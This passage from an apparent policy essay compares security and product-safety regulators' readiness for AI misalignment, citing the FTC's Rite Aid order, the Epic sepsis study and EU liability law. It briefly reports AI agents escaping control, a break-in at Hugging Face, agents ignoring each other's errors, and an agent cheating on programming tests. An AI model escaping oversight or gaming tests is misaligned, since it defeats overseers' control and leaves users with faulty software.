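Political leaders made this decision, and none of the cyber agencies' guidance described earlier recommends anything like it, so it would be unfair to blame the agencies. The Pentagon's own counterintelligence agency had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, while both restrictions were in force.

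The case shows more about security law, under which courts often defer to officials who say something threatens national security. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It called the possible harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, and did not want judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

### Whether safety regulators do better

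Safety regulators aren't necessarily well prepared for misalignment either. Their record with AI is mixed, and the consumer and product laws they enforce were written for dangers such as false advertising and faulty brakes.

In December 2023, the FTC banned the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The harm came from using the system as intended, not from an attack, and threat models tend to miss such cases. The FTC went well beyond containment by also making Rite Aid delete the customers' images and any algorithms developed from them. But Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020, and the order came more than three years after it stopped.

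Software that predicts sepsis is a less flattering example. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked a model from the software company Epic against more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model, and the FDA had not reviewed it. Outside researchers found the problem, even though the FDA had the right expertise.

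A regulator that required a test on unfamiliar patients would have found this failure. It would also have found the failures in the programs that Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of agents built, without knowing that the agents had ignored each other's mistakes. Testing a finished product, like a good security barrier, therefore works without anyone explaining the agents' behaviour. Testing is also better suited than a barrier to catching harm that an agent does within its permissions.

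European law can also require someone to take responsibility. Singhal criticises most rules for advanced models, but approves of how the AI Act's high-risk rules and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive follow responsibility from the developer to the organisation using the system. The Act requires this organisation to assign people to oversee the system. That resembles the remedy that worked in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, except that the experiments put an agent in charge instead of a person. Singhal would go further and trace responsibility back to the people who chose the training data and ranked the model's answers.

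The revised directive applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so someone injured by an AI system can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. But it covers only certain losses, mainly death, injury, and damage to property or private data, and companies can't claim. Hugging Face and the customer who lost a place in the gym queue could not have used it even if European law had applied to their cases, because Hugging Face is a company and the customer's loss isn't covered.

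Safety law's greatest weakness in dealing with misalignment is that it depends on harm. The summer's escapes caused no known deaths or injuries, and several happened during pre-release testing, which the AI Act largely exempts. NIST, NSA and CISA published advice on such incidents within about three months of the Hugging Face break-in. An agent that cheats on programming tests might not come to a product regulator's attention until its software had failed and injured someone, and investigators might then struggle to link the injury to the cheating.
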